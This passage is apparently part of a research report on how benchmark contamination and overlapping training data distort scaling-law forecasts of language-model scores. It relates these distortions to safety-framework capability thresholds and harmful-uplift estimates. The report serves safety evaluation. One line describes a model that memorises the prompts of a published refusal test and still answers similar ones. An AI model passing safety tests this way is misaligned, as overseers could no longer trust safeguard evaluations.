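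Abilities also emerged less suddenly after practice. Without it, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at around 10^22 FLOP, about the compute used to train a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about the compute for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line against log compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after. The sudden rise remained when the Brier score replaced accuracy, so the scoring rule did not cause it in this case.

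A forecaster can use this by giving every model in the ladder the same practice before testing it. The curve then predicts the score of a target given the same practice, which may be higher than the target's score as trained. The method also needs practice questions, which do not exist for many tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a substitute that uses one example from the benchmark and then reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This made models' rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM-8K and MathQA, much more similar. However, the models practise on the same questions that determine their scores, so those scores are hard to compare with ordinary ones.

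There is good evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the question format, so it would be a mistake to call the lead an illusion. When the team scored models by the probability of each answer's full text instead of asking for a letter, the newer models had no significant lead. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use full-text scoring, also showed no lead until the team rewrote them as lettered questions. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both formats, so leakage is a poor explanation for the lead.

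A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well learn some mathematics, and newer models may have led on GSM-8K because they had already learned some from similar training. The experiment shows that such training can close the gap between older and newer models, but it can't show whether the models learned the test's format or mathematics.

### What the best models reach at a given compute

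Changes in training data and methods should show up over time as rising scores at the same compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tracks this with about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, the researchers estimate a boundary that 98% of models stay below, given the compute used to pre-train them:

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·z)

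Here z is the logarithm of pre-training compute, σ is a sigmoid, and the other letters are constants. The models have been through post-training, so the boundary describes roughly the best that developers get from a given amount of pre-training.

The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period, usually three months long, and checked how many models from the next period stayed below it. On four tests (BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and the graduate-level science test GPQA), the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is fairly stable, although 96% would mean twice as many models above the boundary as expected. The check covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so it provides little evidence about extrapolating to larger models.

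On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, newer models exceeded the older boundary too often. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%.

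Base models also scored far below the boundary on these tests, but they were already close to it on MMLU-Pro. A ladder of base models may therefore give a reasonable estimate of a released model's MMLU-Pro score. On mathematics and instruction-following, most of the score comes from later training stages that the ladder leaves out.

The rising boundary for mathematics could come from better training methods, more mathematical data, leaked problems or some combination. The researchers tested for leakage on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February of that year. Models released earlier could not have trained on its problems. The test asks whether later models did better on AIME than their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, would suggest:

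logit(y) = α + β·logit(m) + γ·P

The logit of a score x is log(x / (1 − x)). The AIME score is y, the MATH-500 score is m, and P is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for earlier ones. A positive γ would be a sign of leakage.

With 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a shift at least this large would arise by chance fairly often even without leakage. The researchers say they can't rule out a modest effect. MATH-500 was public before any of these models came out, so its problems could have leaked too. If leakage raised scores on both tests, the comparison would miss some or all of the effect. Conversely, a real improvement at competition mathematics could produce a positive γ if MATH-500 had become too easy to show it.

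### Paraphrased questions in Olmo 3's training data

To find out how common semantic duplicates are, Spiesberger and colleagues searched 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text. This included a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data. An embedding model found the texts most similar to each benchmark question. A language model then judged up to 100 candidates per question from each of five datasets, and a stronger model checked the pairs it flagged.

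Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. They found none for MuSR, a set of puzzles in story form. The post-training data also contained exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since removed those copies. Standard filters would have caught few of the paraphrases. Together, all the filters the researchers tried removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

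The MBPP finding looks reliable, because the judge accepted about 40% of the closely matching texts as duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. A problem counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any one of at least 100 candidates, so a false-positive rate of 1.4% per candidate could produce a figure of 76% even if there were no real duplicates. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, though the second model should have removed many of these errors. The judge also missed up to 30% of some kinds of real duplicate, and the team searched only a small part of the pre-training data, so the team regards its figures as lower bounds.

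The fine-tuning experiments described earlier also included training Olmo 3 on exact copies of test items. The table compares accuracy before and after each kind of training.

| Training data | Questions with copies or duplicates | Other questions from the same test | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, MuSR | 66% → 88% | 66% → 87% | 28% → 28% |
| Semantic duplicates, MuSR | 66% → 86–88% | 66% → 86–88% | 28% → 28–30% |
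| Exact copies, MBPP | 46% → 63% | 46% → 49% | 55% → 49% |
| Semantic duplicates, MBPP | 46% → 55% | 46% → 54% | 55% → 67% |

On MuSR, scores on unseen puzzles rose by up to 22 points, so the model had learned something about this kind of puzzle rather than just recalling answers. Worked solutions written by a stronger model helped it learn.

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mainly improved scores on the copied half. Training on semantic duplicates also improved scores on the other half and on HumanEval, the control. The tests are small, so each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The 12-point rise on HumanEval is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, if the two scores are treated as independent. The 6-point fall after training on exact copies could easily be chance.

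ZebraLogic didn't fit either pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of its puzzles barely changed scores, but the most heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy from 37% to 28%. The researchers suspect that those duplicates had become too unlike the originals.

These experiments used high concentrations of duplicates, so the team also tried to imitate a natural concentration. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than models fine-tuned on clean data.

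The dose of duplicates is realistic only by analogy, because short Python functions are common on the web, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR puzzles. The added duplicates also made up 5% of the fine-tuning data in total. For Olmo 3, the contaminated and clean models did not differ on the other puzzles after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

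### Shallow fitting or real skill

A model that gains 15 points from training on related data may have adapted to one test or become better at the subject. Adaptation seems to explain the MMLU lead that disappeared when the format changed. It also seems to explain why matched data raised scores on ten tests and lowered them on 39 others. The MBPP duplicates, however, probably taught the model some programming.

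Checking whether the score on a control benchmark also rises is more informative than testing unseen questions from the same benchmark, where a gain is inconclusive, as MuSR shows. The control should have a different source and format, and the developer should not have chosen training data to match it.

Suppose added mathematics data raises a model's score on multiple-choice rate problems from 60% to 75%. The developer then tests the model, with and without the added data, on new rate problems that ask for a written number. If the added data raises this score from 40% to 54%, the model has probably learned to solve rate problems. If the score rises only to 41%, most of the original gain came from the multiple-choice format or from habits specific to the first test.

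The control has to be able to show an improvement, and the detective stories may have been too hard to show one. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, and a model could become much better at logic without improving on them. A control can also be too similar to the test. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python functions, so a gain on both is weaker evidence that the model would do better on a large software project.

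Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that the distinction may not matter. If developers can put examples of every common task into the training data, a model could be useful even if it generalises poorly beyond them. That may be a reasonable way to build a product, but a forecaster usually wants the score as a guide to performance on work that isn't on the test, and shallow gains make it an unreliable one.

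The same check can explain a missed forecast. Suppose the developer has fitted curves for both tests on the ladder. If the target beats both forecasts by a similar multiple of compute, the new data probably improved the skill. If it beats only the forecast for the test that the data resembles, the extra points are probably specific to that test.

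## Finding the overlap and correcting the forecast

A developer can search its own training data for copies of test questions, ideally before it trains the ladder of small models, when the copies are easier to remove. An outsider usually has only the finished model and must infer from its answers whether the training data included test questions. Neither method finds all the overlap, so a forecaster also has to correct for the overlap that is found and allow for any that may have been missed.

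### Matching word sequences

The search that takes the least compute looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both a test question and the training data. It reliably finds reprinted questions. But it is hard to decide how much overlap makes a question a copy, and the estimated effect of a leak depends heavily on that decision.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four matching rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Each rule gives a question a score between 0 and 1, and flags it as copied if the score passes a threshold:

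- Token match uses the share of the question's tokens that lie in any matching run.
- N-gram match uses the share of the question's runs that match.
- Token extend works like token match, but lets a run continue past a few tokens that differ.
- Longest match uses only the single longest matching run, and takes its share of the question's tokens.

To judge the rules, the team calculated an estimated performance gain (EPG) for each model:

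EPG = score on the whole test − score on the questions that the rule did not flag

If the unflagged questions give the clean score p, this equals the inflation in the earlier formula, S − p. That holds only if the rule flags the right questions, copied questions are about as hard as the rest, and training on them did not help with the others.

For each model and benchmark, the team chose the threshold that gave the largest value of

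z = EPG / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full test and N is the number of unflagged questions. Dividing by the standard error stops the choice from resting on a handful of leftover questions.

Longest match found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, while each of the other rules found a gain in 33 to 37 combinations. On GSM-8K, MBPP and MATH, only longest match found any gain. A likely reason is that the other rules add up short matches from unrelated documents, so a mathematics problem can look half copied because it contains stock phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of".

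The length of the run matters too. With runs of 10 tokens, 33.8% of PIQA questions had at least one match in Llama 1's training data, and with runs of 8 tokens, 67.9% did. The additional questions raised the estimated gain, so they were probably not false alarms. Ignoring runs that occur only once in the training data also missed questions that seemed to help the model. Allowing a few mismatched tokens made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues think earlier model reports found little effect from leaks partly because their matching rules were too strict.

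For the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1, the estimated gain from training-data overlap was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big-Bench Hard. Some of this may come from the method, because choosing the threshold with the strongest effect also picks up chance differences. The flagged questions might also have been easier.

The best threshold also changes with model size, which makes forecasting harder. One GSM-8K question asks how many wheels will be left after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and Llama 1's training data contains a passage with the same 73 motorcycles but a different number of cars. The two larger Llama models got the question right and the two smaller ones got it wrong. One question is weak evidence, but Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern across several benchmarks, with larger models benefiting from matches that didn't appear to help smaller ones.

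They therefore recommend a separate threshold for each model. In a scaling ladder, this would mean scoring each model on a different set of questions, so the trend would mix changes in ability with changes in the test. It seems safer to exclude every question flagged at any model size when scoring the whole ladder and the target.

Matching also misses most paraphrases, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they tried published filters on Olmo 3's data.

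### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrases, a developer can compare embeddings of the test questions and the training text, then have a language model judge the closest pairs, as in the Olmo 3 study. The judge is necessary because cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, doesn't reliably identify duplicates by itself. Among the most similar 0.1% of pairs, almost none at the lower end were true duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those with a similarity above 0.8.

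The search also has to check many candidates for each problem. Only 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, but 76% had one among the hundred closest matches in each dataset. Checking only the closest match would have missed most of the affected problems.

Searching all of Beam's training data would take at most a few per cent as much compute as the main training run, not counting the judge. That is roughly what a developer might use for a ladder. Embedding 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. If a token averages four bytes, Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens come to about 95 terabytes, which would take nearly 6,000 processor-days to embed at that rate. Beam's main run took more than 160,000 processor-days, on faster processors.

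Many developers still search only part of their data this way. The developers of a small model for robots and other devices describe their procedure in *IronLLM* (2026). They checked the pre-training data for matching runs of five words, giving rarer runs more weight, and used embeddings only on the fine-tuning data. A language model judged the pairs with a similarity above 0.8, and people then inspected them. This leaves paraphrases in the pre-training data unexamined, along with any duplicates below the cut-off. (A similarity of 0.8 from one embedding model is not equivalent to 0.8 from another, so the share of duplicates that the cut-off misses is hard to guess from the Olmo 3 results.)

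IronLLM's developers also excluded training items that were related to a test question but written independently. Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates more broadly and would count some of those items. Two competent teams could therefore report very different amounts of contamination in the same data, so a forecaster should ask for the definition along with the percentage.

It is particularly hard to decide what counts as contamination for factual questions. Singh and colleagues point out that a model can answer them only if its training data contains the facts in some form, so treating every sentence that states a tested fact as contamination would leave the model nothing to learn those facts from.

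### Watermarked benchmarks

The creator of a new benchmark can make leaks easier to detect by hiding a statistical pattern in the questions. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, describe a method with three steps:

1. A language model rewords each question. At every token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the program raises the probability of green tokens. The finished question contains more of them than chance would produce.
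2. The creator publishes only the reworded questions.
3. To test a suspect model, someone with access to its predictions feeds it the questions and records the most likely next token at each position. A model that never trained on the test should pick green tokens about half the time.

The bias in a contaminated model is slight, but a benchmark has many tokens to measure it on. After a model had trained on ARC-Easy 16 times, 53% of its 47,000 scored predictions were green. The probability of an excess that large in a clean model is below 10^(−38).

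Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, adding watermarked versions of three tests. The table shows the rise in accuracy and the p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as many green predictions from a model that had never trained on the test. (The paper describes it as a limit on the probability that the model is clean, which is a common misreading of p-values.)

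| Passes over the test | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p < 10^(−12) |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10^(−12) | +24.9 points, p < 10^(−12) | +23.5 points, p < 10^(−12) |

The method detected inflation of 4 to 5 points on two of the tests. It gave only weak evidence of the 3-point rise on ARC-Challenge, which has the fewest tokens to score.

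The questions behind these accuracies used a different template from the training data. With the same template, 16 passes raised the ARC-Easy score by about 32 points instead of 18, so the wording around a question affects how much the model recalls. A forecaster who changes the template between the ladder and the target will also change the inflation.

Watermarking has to happen before a benchmark's release, so it cannot help with tests already in circulation. It works poorly for mathematics and code because there are few ways to reword a precise problem. It also cannot detect training on a semantic duplicate in somebody else's words, which would not carry the pattern. A low p-value establishes only that the model trained on the test, so a forecaster still needs q and m to work out how much the score is inflated.

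### Testing a model without its training data

An outsider can start by changing the questions. For example, the taps in the earlier question could take 10 and 15 hours instead of 6 and 3, which makes the answer 6 hours. A model that relies on a memorised answer will probably fail, as Schaeffer and colleagues' small models did on altered MATH problems.

A drop in the score doesn't prove a leak, though, because the new versions may be harder or easier than the originals. When Sander and colleagues reworded MMLU questions without a watermark, the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 38% to 42%. Testing both versions on a model known not to have trained on the questions would reveal any difference in difficulty.

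A model whose score does not drop may still be contaminated. Sander and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who found that training on reworded questions is enough to raise the score on the originals. A model trained on many variants of the tap question should be able to answer another.

Further training can give another hint of overlap. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) suggests that if a model's test score falls after fine-tuning on ordinary practice problems, the fine-tuning may have overwritten memorised answers. The drop could also reflect damage to the model's abilities, as developers usually assume, so a control benchmark is needed to tell the two apart.

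*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes a less direct approach. One copy of a model passes a question on in full, and another copy answers it. In a second setup, several copies each delete parts of the question, reword it and add irrelevant text, and the answering copy receives all the damaged versions together. Song and colleagues argue that a model that hasn't trained on the test questions should not do better with the damaged versions, yet many models did. This is weak evidence of a leak, because several rewrites may help just by having the model process the question several times. Each score also has a standard error of up to 5 points, since the test used 100 questions from one benchmark.

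Questions written after the model's training data was collected are a stronger check, because the model cannot have seen copies of them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Sander and colleagues, wrote new problems in the style of GSM-8K and found that many models scored significantly lower on them than on the originals. A developer that keeps its ladder models can test the whole ladder on the new questions and fit a separate curve to those scores.

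New questions can still resemble old ones. If training on duplicates improves a model at one kind of puzzle, as it did on MuSR, its scores on new puzzles of that kind will also be inflated. New tests also tend to be short. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. This helps explain why the AIME comparison in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* could not rule out a modest leak even with 90 models.

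A control benchmark can reveal such a gain, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing a control result beside every benchmark score. Comparing the two results doesn't show what caused a gap, which might be copied questions, duplicates or practice in the format. The comparison also fails if the control has leaked into the training data.

### Why detectors struggle with reasoning models

Researchers have tried many ways to recognise training questions from a model's behaviour, such as checking whether it assigns unusually high probability to its answers. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these methods on models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They trained the models on half the questions from each of six tests and measured how well each method distinguished those questions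 from the other half.

When the leak occurred during fine-tuning, several methods detected it moderately well. Later reinforcement learning weakened them, although the scores remained inflated. After that stage the contaminated model averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through both stages on clean data. (The paper gives the remaining inflation as 7 points, but that compares it to a clean model without reinforcement learning.)

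Detection was even worse when the leak came at the very end of training. Most of the methods did little better than guessing, although the models' average scores had risen by 3 to 12 points.

Wang and colleagues found that the models had also become more confident on the half of the questions they had not trained on. They suspect that the models learned to reason about such problems instead of memorising particular solutions. A method that compares the two halves then finds little difference, even though the scores on both may be too high.

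For a reasoning model, a negative result from such a detector is almost no evidence that the score is clean. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more checkpoints from the middle of training so that outsiders can test a model before later stages weaken the signs of contamination. A developer forecasting its own model's scores already has those checkpoints and can test them as training proceeds.

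### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer trains a ladder of three models to forecast the score of a target model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The logit of the clean score x, log(x / (1 − x)), rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining 0.6 for each tenfold increase. Copies of 30% of the test questions have leaked into the training data, so q = 0.3, and m, the chance of answering a copied question from memory, rises along the ladder.

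| Compute (FLOP) | Clean score | Logit of clean score | m | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 11.9% | −2.0 | 0 | 11.9% |
| 10^21 | 19.8% | −1.4 | 0.1 | 22.2% |
| 10^22 | 31.0% | −0.8 | 0.3 | 37.2% |

Extending the clean trend to 10^24 FLOP gives a logit of 0.4, or a score of 59.9%. The developer sees only the observed scores, whose logits are −2.0, −1.25 and −0.52. These also lie almost on a straight line, so the fit looks normal. Extending that line gives a forecast of 72.2%.

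The target's score depends on how much it memorises. If m is 0.8, the target scores 69.5%, which is within 3 points of the forecast. The developer may conclude that the method works, although the clean score is 59.9%. If the target trains on so much fresh text that it forgets the copies, m is 0 and it scores 59.9%, so the same forecast is 12 points too high.

The forecast was higher than any score the leak could produce. The target model would score 71.9% if it had memorized every copied question, but the fitted line isn't capped at that score.

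Subject data can cause the opposite error. Suppose the ladder is clean, so the forecast is 59.9%, and the developer gives the target extra material on the tested subject near the end of training. If this adds 0.8 to the logit, the target scores 76.9%, which is 17 points above the forecast. Removing copied questions would not correct this error, because there are none.

### Refitting on uncopied questions

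Once a developer has identified the copied questions, it can rescore the ladder without them and refit the curve. In the invented example, the clean scores come from the remaining 70% of the questions, and the new forecast is 59.9%.

Experiments by Bordt and colleagues support this correction for multiple-choice tests. In the earlier calculation from their results, only the line fitted to held-out questions came close to the larger model's clean score. However, they knew exactly which questions they had copied and had removed near-identical ones from the rest of the test.

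MuSR shows how the correction can fail. After training on exact copies of half the puzzles, Olmo 3 improved by more than 20 points on both halves. The EPG formula would put the gain at only 0.3 points, so refitting on the uncopied half would have removed almost none of the increase.

Removing questions also makes the curve noisier. If 700 of the invented test's 1,000 questions remain, random variation in the three ladder scores gives the forecast a standard error of about 5 points, assuming the models' errors are independent. A developer that removes every doubtful question may replace a known bias with a larger random error.

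### Holding the dose equal

If some copies have to stay, the developer can try to give the ladder and the target the same dose. This avoids gross mismatches, such as a ladder that repeats a leaked dataset ten times and a target that sees it once, but the experiments suggest that it does not keep score inflation constant.

Sander and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same number of tokens. The model with 1 billion parameters gained about 6 points on MMLU after 4 passes over the test, while models with 360 million and 135 million parameters needed 8 and 16 passes to gain as much. With the same number of passes, the larger models would have gained more. Bordt and colleagues' results with a fixed token budget are consistent with this.

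Matching the dose can also conflict with matching q. When the small model trains on a random twentieth of the target's data, as in the earlier case, the dose is about right but q is too low. Giving the small model all the leaked questions would match q but make the dose 20 times too high. A developer can match both only if each question has many copies.

Even a perfect match would improve only the forecast of the observed score, and the clean score would remain unknown.

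### Training the ladder twice

A developer who suspects that a dataset overlaps the test can train the ladder once with it and once without it, replacing the removed tokens with fresh text so that both versions have the same total. If one ladder takes 1% of the target's compute, the pair takes 2%. The clean version provides the curve for forecasting p, and the gap between the two versions at each size measures the effect of the suspect data.

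In the invented example, the gaps are 0, 2.4 and 6.2 points. From these the developer could tell that the dataset inflates the score and that the effect grows with model size, but not the value of m in the target. That could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how much the larger model memorises and how much fresh text follows the copies. If the ladder included only the smallest models, it would show no gap, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the dataset is harmless.

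The comparison has good experimental support. Bordt and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Schaeffer and colleagues all compared models trained with and without copied questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues did the same for paraphrases during fine-tuning. None of them used the effect they measured to correct a forecast for a much larger model, so the last step relies on extrapolation.

Removing a whole dataset also removes anything useful that models would learn from it. If the suspect data is a collection of mathematics websites, the gap between the two ladders will reflect both copied answers and real improvement, and running a control benchmark on both ladders can help separate them. The same design works for subject data added late in training. The developer finishes each small run with and without the planned data and checks whether the difference in logits stays constant as the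 models grow.

Some developers may prefer to add a known number of copies of test questions to the training data deliberately. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* is a 2026 paper on this approach, and Bordt and colleagues' experiments show why deliberate copies can be useful. If a developer inserts a random selection of test questions a known number of times, it can compare scores on those questions with scores on the rest and measure m directly at each model size. However, the inserted questions no longer give a clean score for any model trained on that data.

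### Widening the interval

Some uncertainty will remain after all of this, and the forecast should include it. For a leak, the formula for S gives limits. Since m lies between 0 and 1, the clean score must satisfy:

(S − q) / (1 − q) ≤ p ≤ S

The target that scored 69.5% with q = 0.3 therefore has a clean score between 56.4% and 69.5%. If the developer's search was not thorough enough to rule out q = 0.5, the lower limit falls to 39%. A better search for duplicates narrows the interval even when the developer can do nothing about the copies it finds.

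These limits are calculated from the formula, so they depend on its assumptions. They fail if training on copies of some questions helps with others, as on MuSR, or if the leaked questions were unusually easy or hard. They also leave out the error from extrapolating from three small models, which the forecaster has to add.

Subject data has no comparable upper limit below 100%, so the range has to come from past measurements. The Apple researchers measured compute multipliers of 1.8 to 10.4 for matched data on individual tests. In the invented example, multipliers in that range would raise the clean forecast from 59.9% to between 63% and 73%. The late material in the example had the same effect as about 22 times the compute, so an interval based on those measurements would have missed the target's score of 76.9%.

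## Comparing a forecast with a capability threshold

A developer with a forecast and an interval around it still has to decide whether to prepare safeguards. The decision depends on where the threshold lies, how well the benchmark tracks the dangerous ability, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Safety frameworks mostly describe these factors in words, so the developer has to supply the numbers.

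### How forecasts enter the frameworks

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Text | Use of forecasts | What triggers an evaluation | Margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|
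| OpenAI | None required before training, but a forecast can bring an unfinished model under the framework | A deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, including every frontier model planned for release | No number |
| Anthropic | None required before training | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | No number |
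| Google DeepMind | Alert levels that look ahead to the next round of tests | Regular testing of the most powerful models | A safety buffer of unstated size |
| EU code | Estimates of when the developer will have a model in a higher risk tier | Points that the developer sets in advance, such as an amount of compute | Required, but the developer chooses the size |

Anthropic does not require a forecast from smaller models. OpenAI's sections on measuring capabilities and choosing safeguards do not mention extrapolating from them either.

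OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and requires extra safeguards for any model it forecasts will reach Critical. It also treats any single round of test results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. This is a reason to leave a margin between the forecast and the threshold, but it doesn't determine how large that margin should be.

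Forecasting has been one of the aims of OpenAI's framework since *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it.

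Anthropic used to rely more on scaling trends. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full evaluation after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Effective compute is much like the compute multiplier described earlier, applied to a model's performance on relevant tasks. The policy also required evaluators to forecast informally how test results would change before the next round.

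Overlap distorts this measure. In the worked example, the leak raises the target's score from 59.9% to 69.5%, as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. If this were the only benchmark used, memorised answers would therefore trigger a full evaluation. The late subject material has about the same effect as 22 times the compute, so it would also trigger a full evaluation, but only near the end of the run.

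The first version of the policy also had a buffer of six times the effective compute between current models and a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports in its change log that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and dropped the number in October 2024, adding that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Version 3.4 has no such buffer, but expectations still matter for the automated research threshold, which a model can cross if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.

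The EU code comes closest to requiring both a forecast and a margin. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks, including an earlier version of Anthropic's, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and it is hard to set the size of a margin without that definition.

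### From a score to a safeguard

Most thresholds describe something a person or model could do in the world, while a forecast predicts a test score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including two that are defined without a benchmark score. A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It reaches the threshold set by Magic, a smaller developer, if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten.

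A developer therefore goes through four steps, and overlap can affect each of them:

1. **Forecast score.** Leaked questions in the ladder's data can bend the curve, and subject data planned only for the target is missing from it.
2. **Measured score.** The finished model may have memorised the same questions. Its score then agrees with the forecast, and the agreement looks like confirmation.
3. **Judged ability.** OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, meaning scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal advisory group considers these results along with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. If the training data contains practice in the test's format, the same score may correspond to less real ability than it did for earlier models.
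4. **Safeguard.** Developers also test whether safeguards work. If the prompts in a published refusal test are in the training data, a model could learn to refuse those prompts and still answer similar ones.

The third step depends most on judgement. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Jackson and colleagues object that many cyber thresholds rely solely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They propose combining several kinds of evidence in a model of the probability of harm, which would reduce the weight of any one contaminated test if the other evidence does not come from tests with the same leak.

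### Predicting harmful uplift from public benchmarks

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a more direct way to get from benchmark scores to harm. They define harmful uplift as the ratio between people's performance on a harmful task with a model's help and their performance without it:

U = performance with the model / performance without the model

A ratio of 1 means that people do no better with the model than without it, when they can still use ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 5 means that they do five times as well with the model. For ethical reasons, experimenters use safer tasks that resemble the harmful one.

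These experiments can take months, and developers release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a regression to the results for older models and using it to predict uplift from public benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are the benchmark scores, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on the corresponding benchmark. Human experiments would still be used for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

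If overlap inflates the score on each benchmark i by Iᵢ points, this formula overstates the uplift by the sum of the βᵢ·Iᵢ. The researchers suggest HumanEval, a programming test, as one predictor of cyber uplift. Singh and colleagues estimated that overlap raised the largest Llama 1 model's score on that test by 18 points. If each point added 0.05 to the predicted uplift (an invented figure), a gain of that size would add 0.9.

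Leaks in the older models would cause a different error. If the regression uses one benchmark, and inflation varies between the older models but is unrelated to their clean scores, the inflation acts as noise and pulls β towards zero. If the standard deviation of the inflation is half that of the clean scores, β falls by a fifth. The formula would then underestimate the extra uplift from a real gain in ability, which is the more dangerous of the two errors.

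There is also little data to fit. The researchers' review of published studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from five studies. Two of the studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of task, drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and found ratios of 2.1 and 1.5. With so much variation between measurements of one model, a regression on several benchmarks could fit the old results closely and predict new ones badly.

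The proposal is still a reasonable way to choose which models to test on people. A leaked benchmark would then lead the developer to run an unnecessary experiment. Subject data that increases uplift without raising the chosen benchmark scores is a bigger problem, because the developer might skip an experiment it needed.

### A threshold at 65%

Suppose a developer decides that a clean score of 65% on the worked example's benchmark indicates a dangerous ability. The table shows how the example's results compare with that threshold. The last row adds a case in which the training data contains both the leak and the late subject material.

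| Training data | Forecast | Measured score | Clean score | Does the forecast trigger safeguards? | Does the model need them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, and the target memorises most copies | 72.2% | 69.5% | 59.9% | Yes | No |
| Leak, but the target forgets the copies | 72.2% | 59.9% | 59.9% | Yes | No |
| No leak, subject material added late | 59.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% | No | Yes |
| Leak and late subject material | 72.2% | 82.4% | 76.9% | Yes | Yes |

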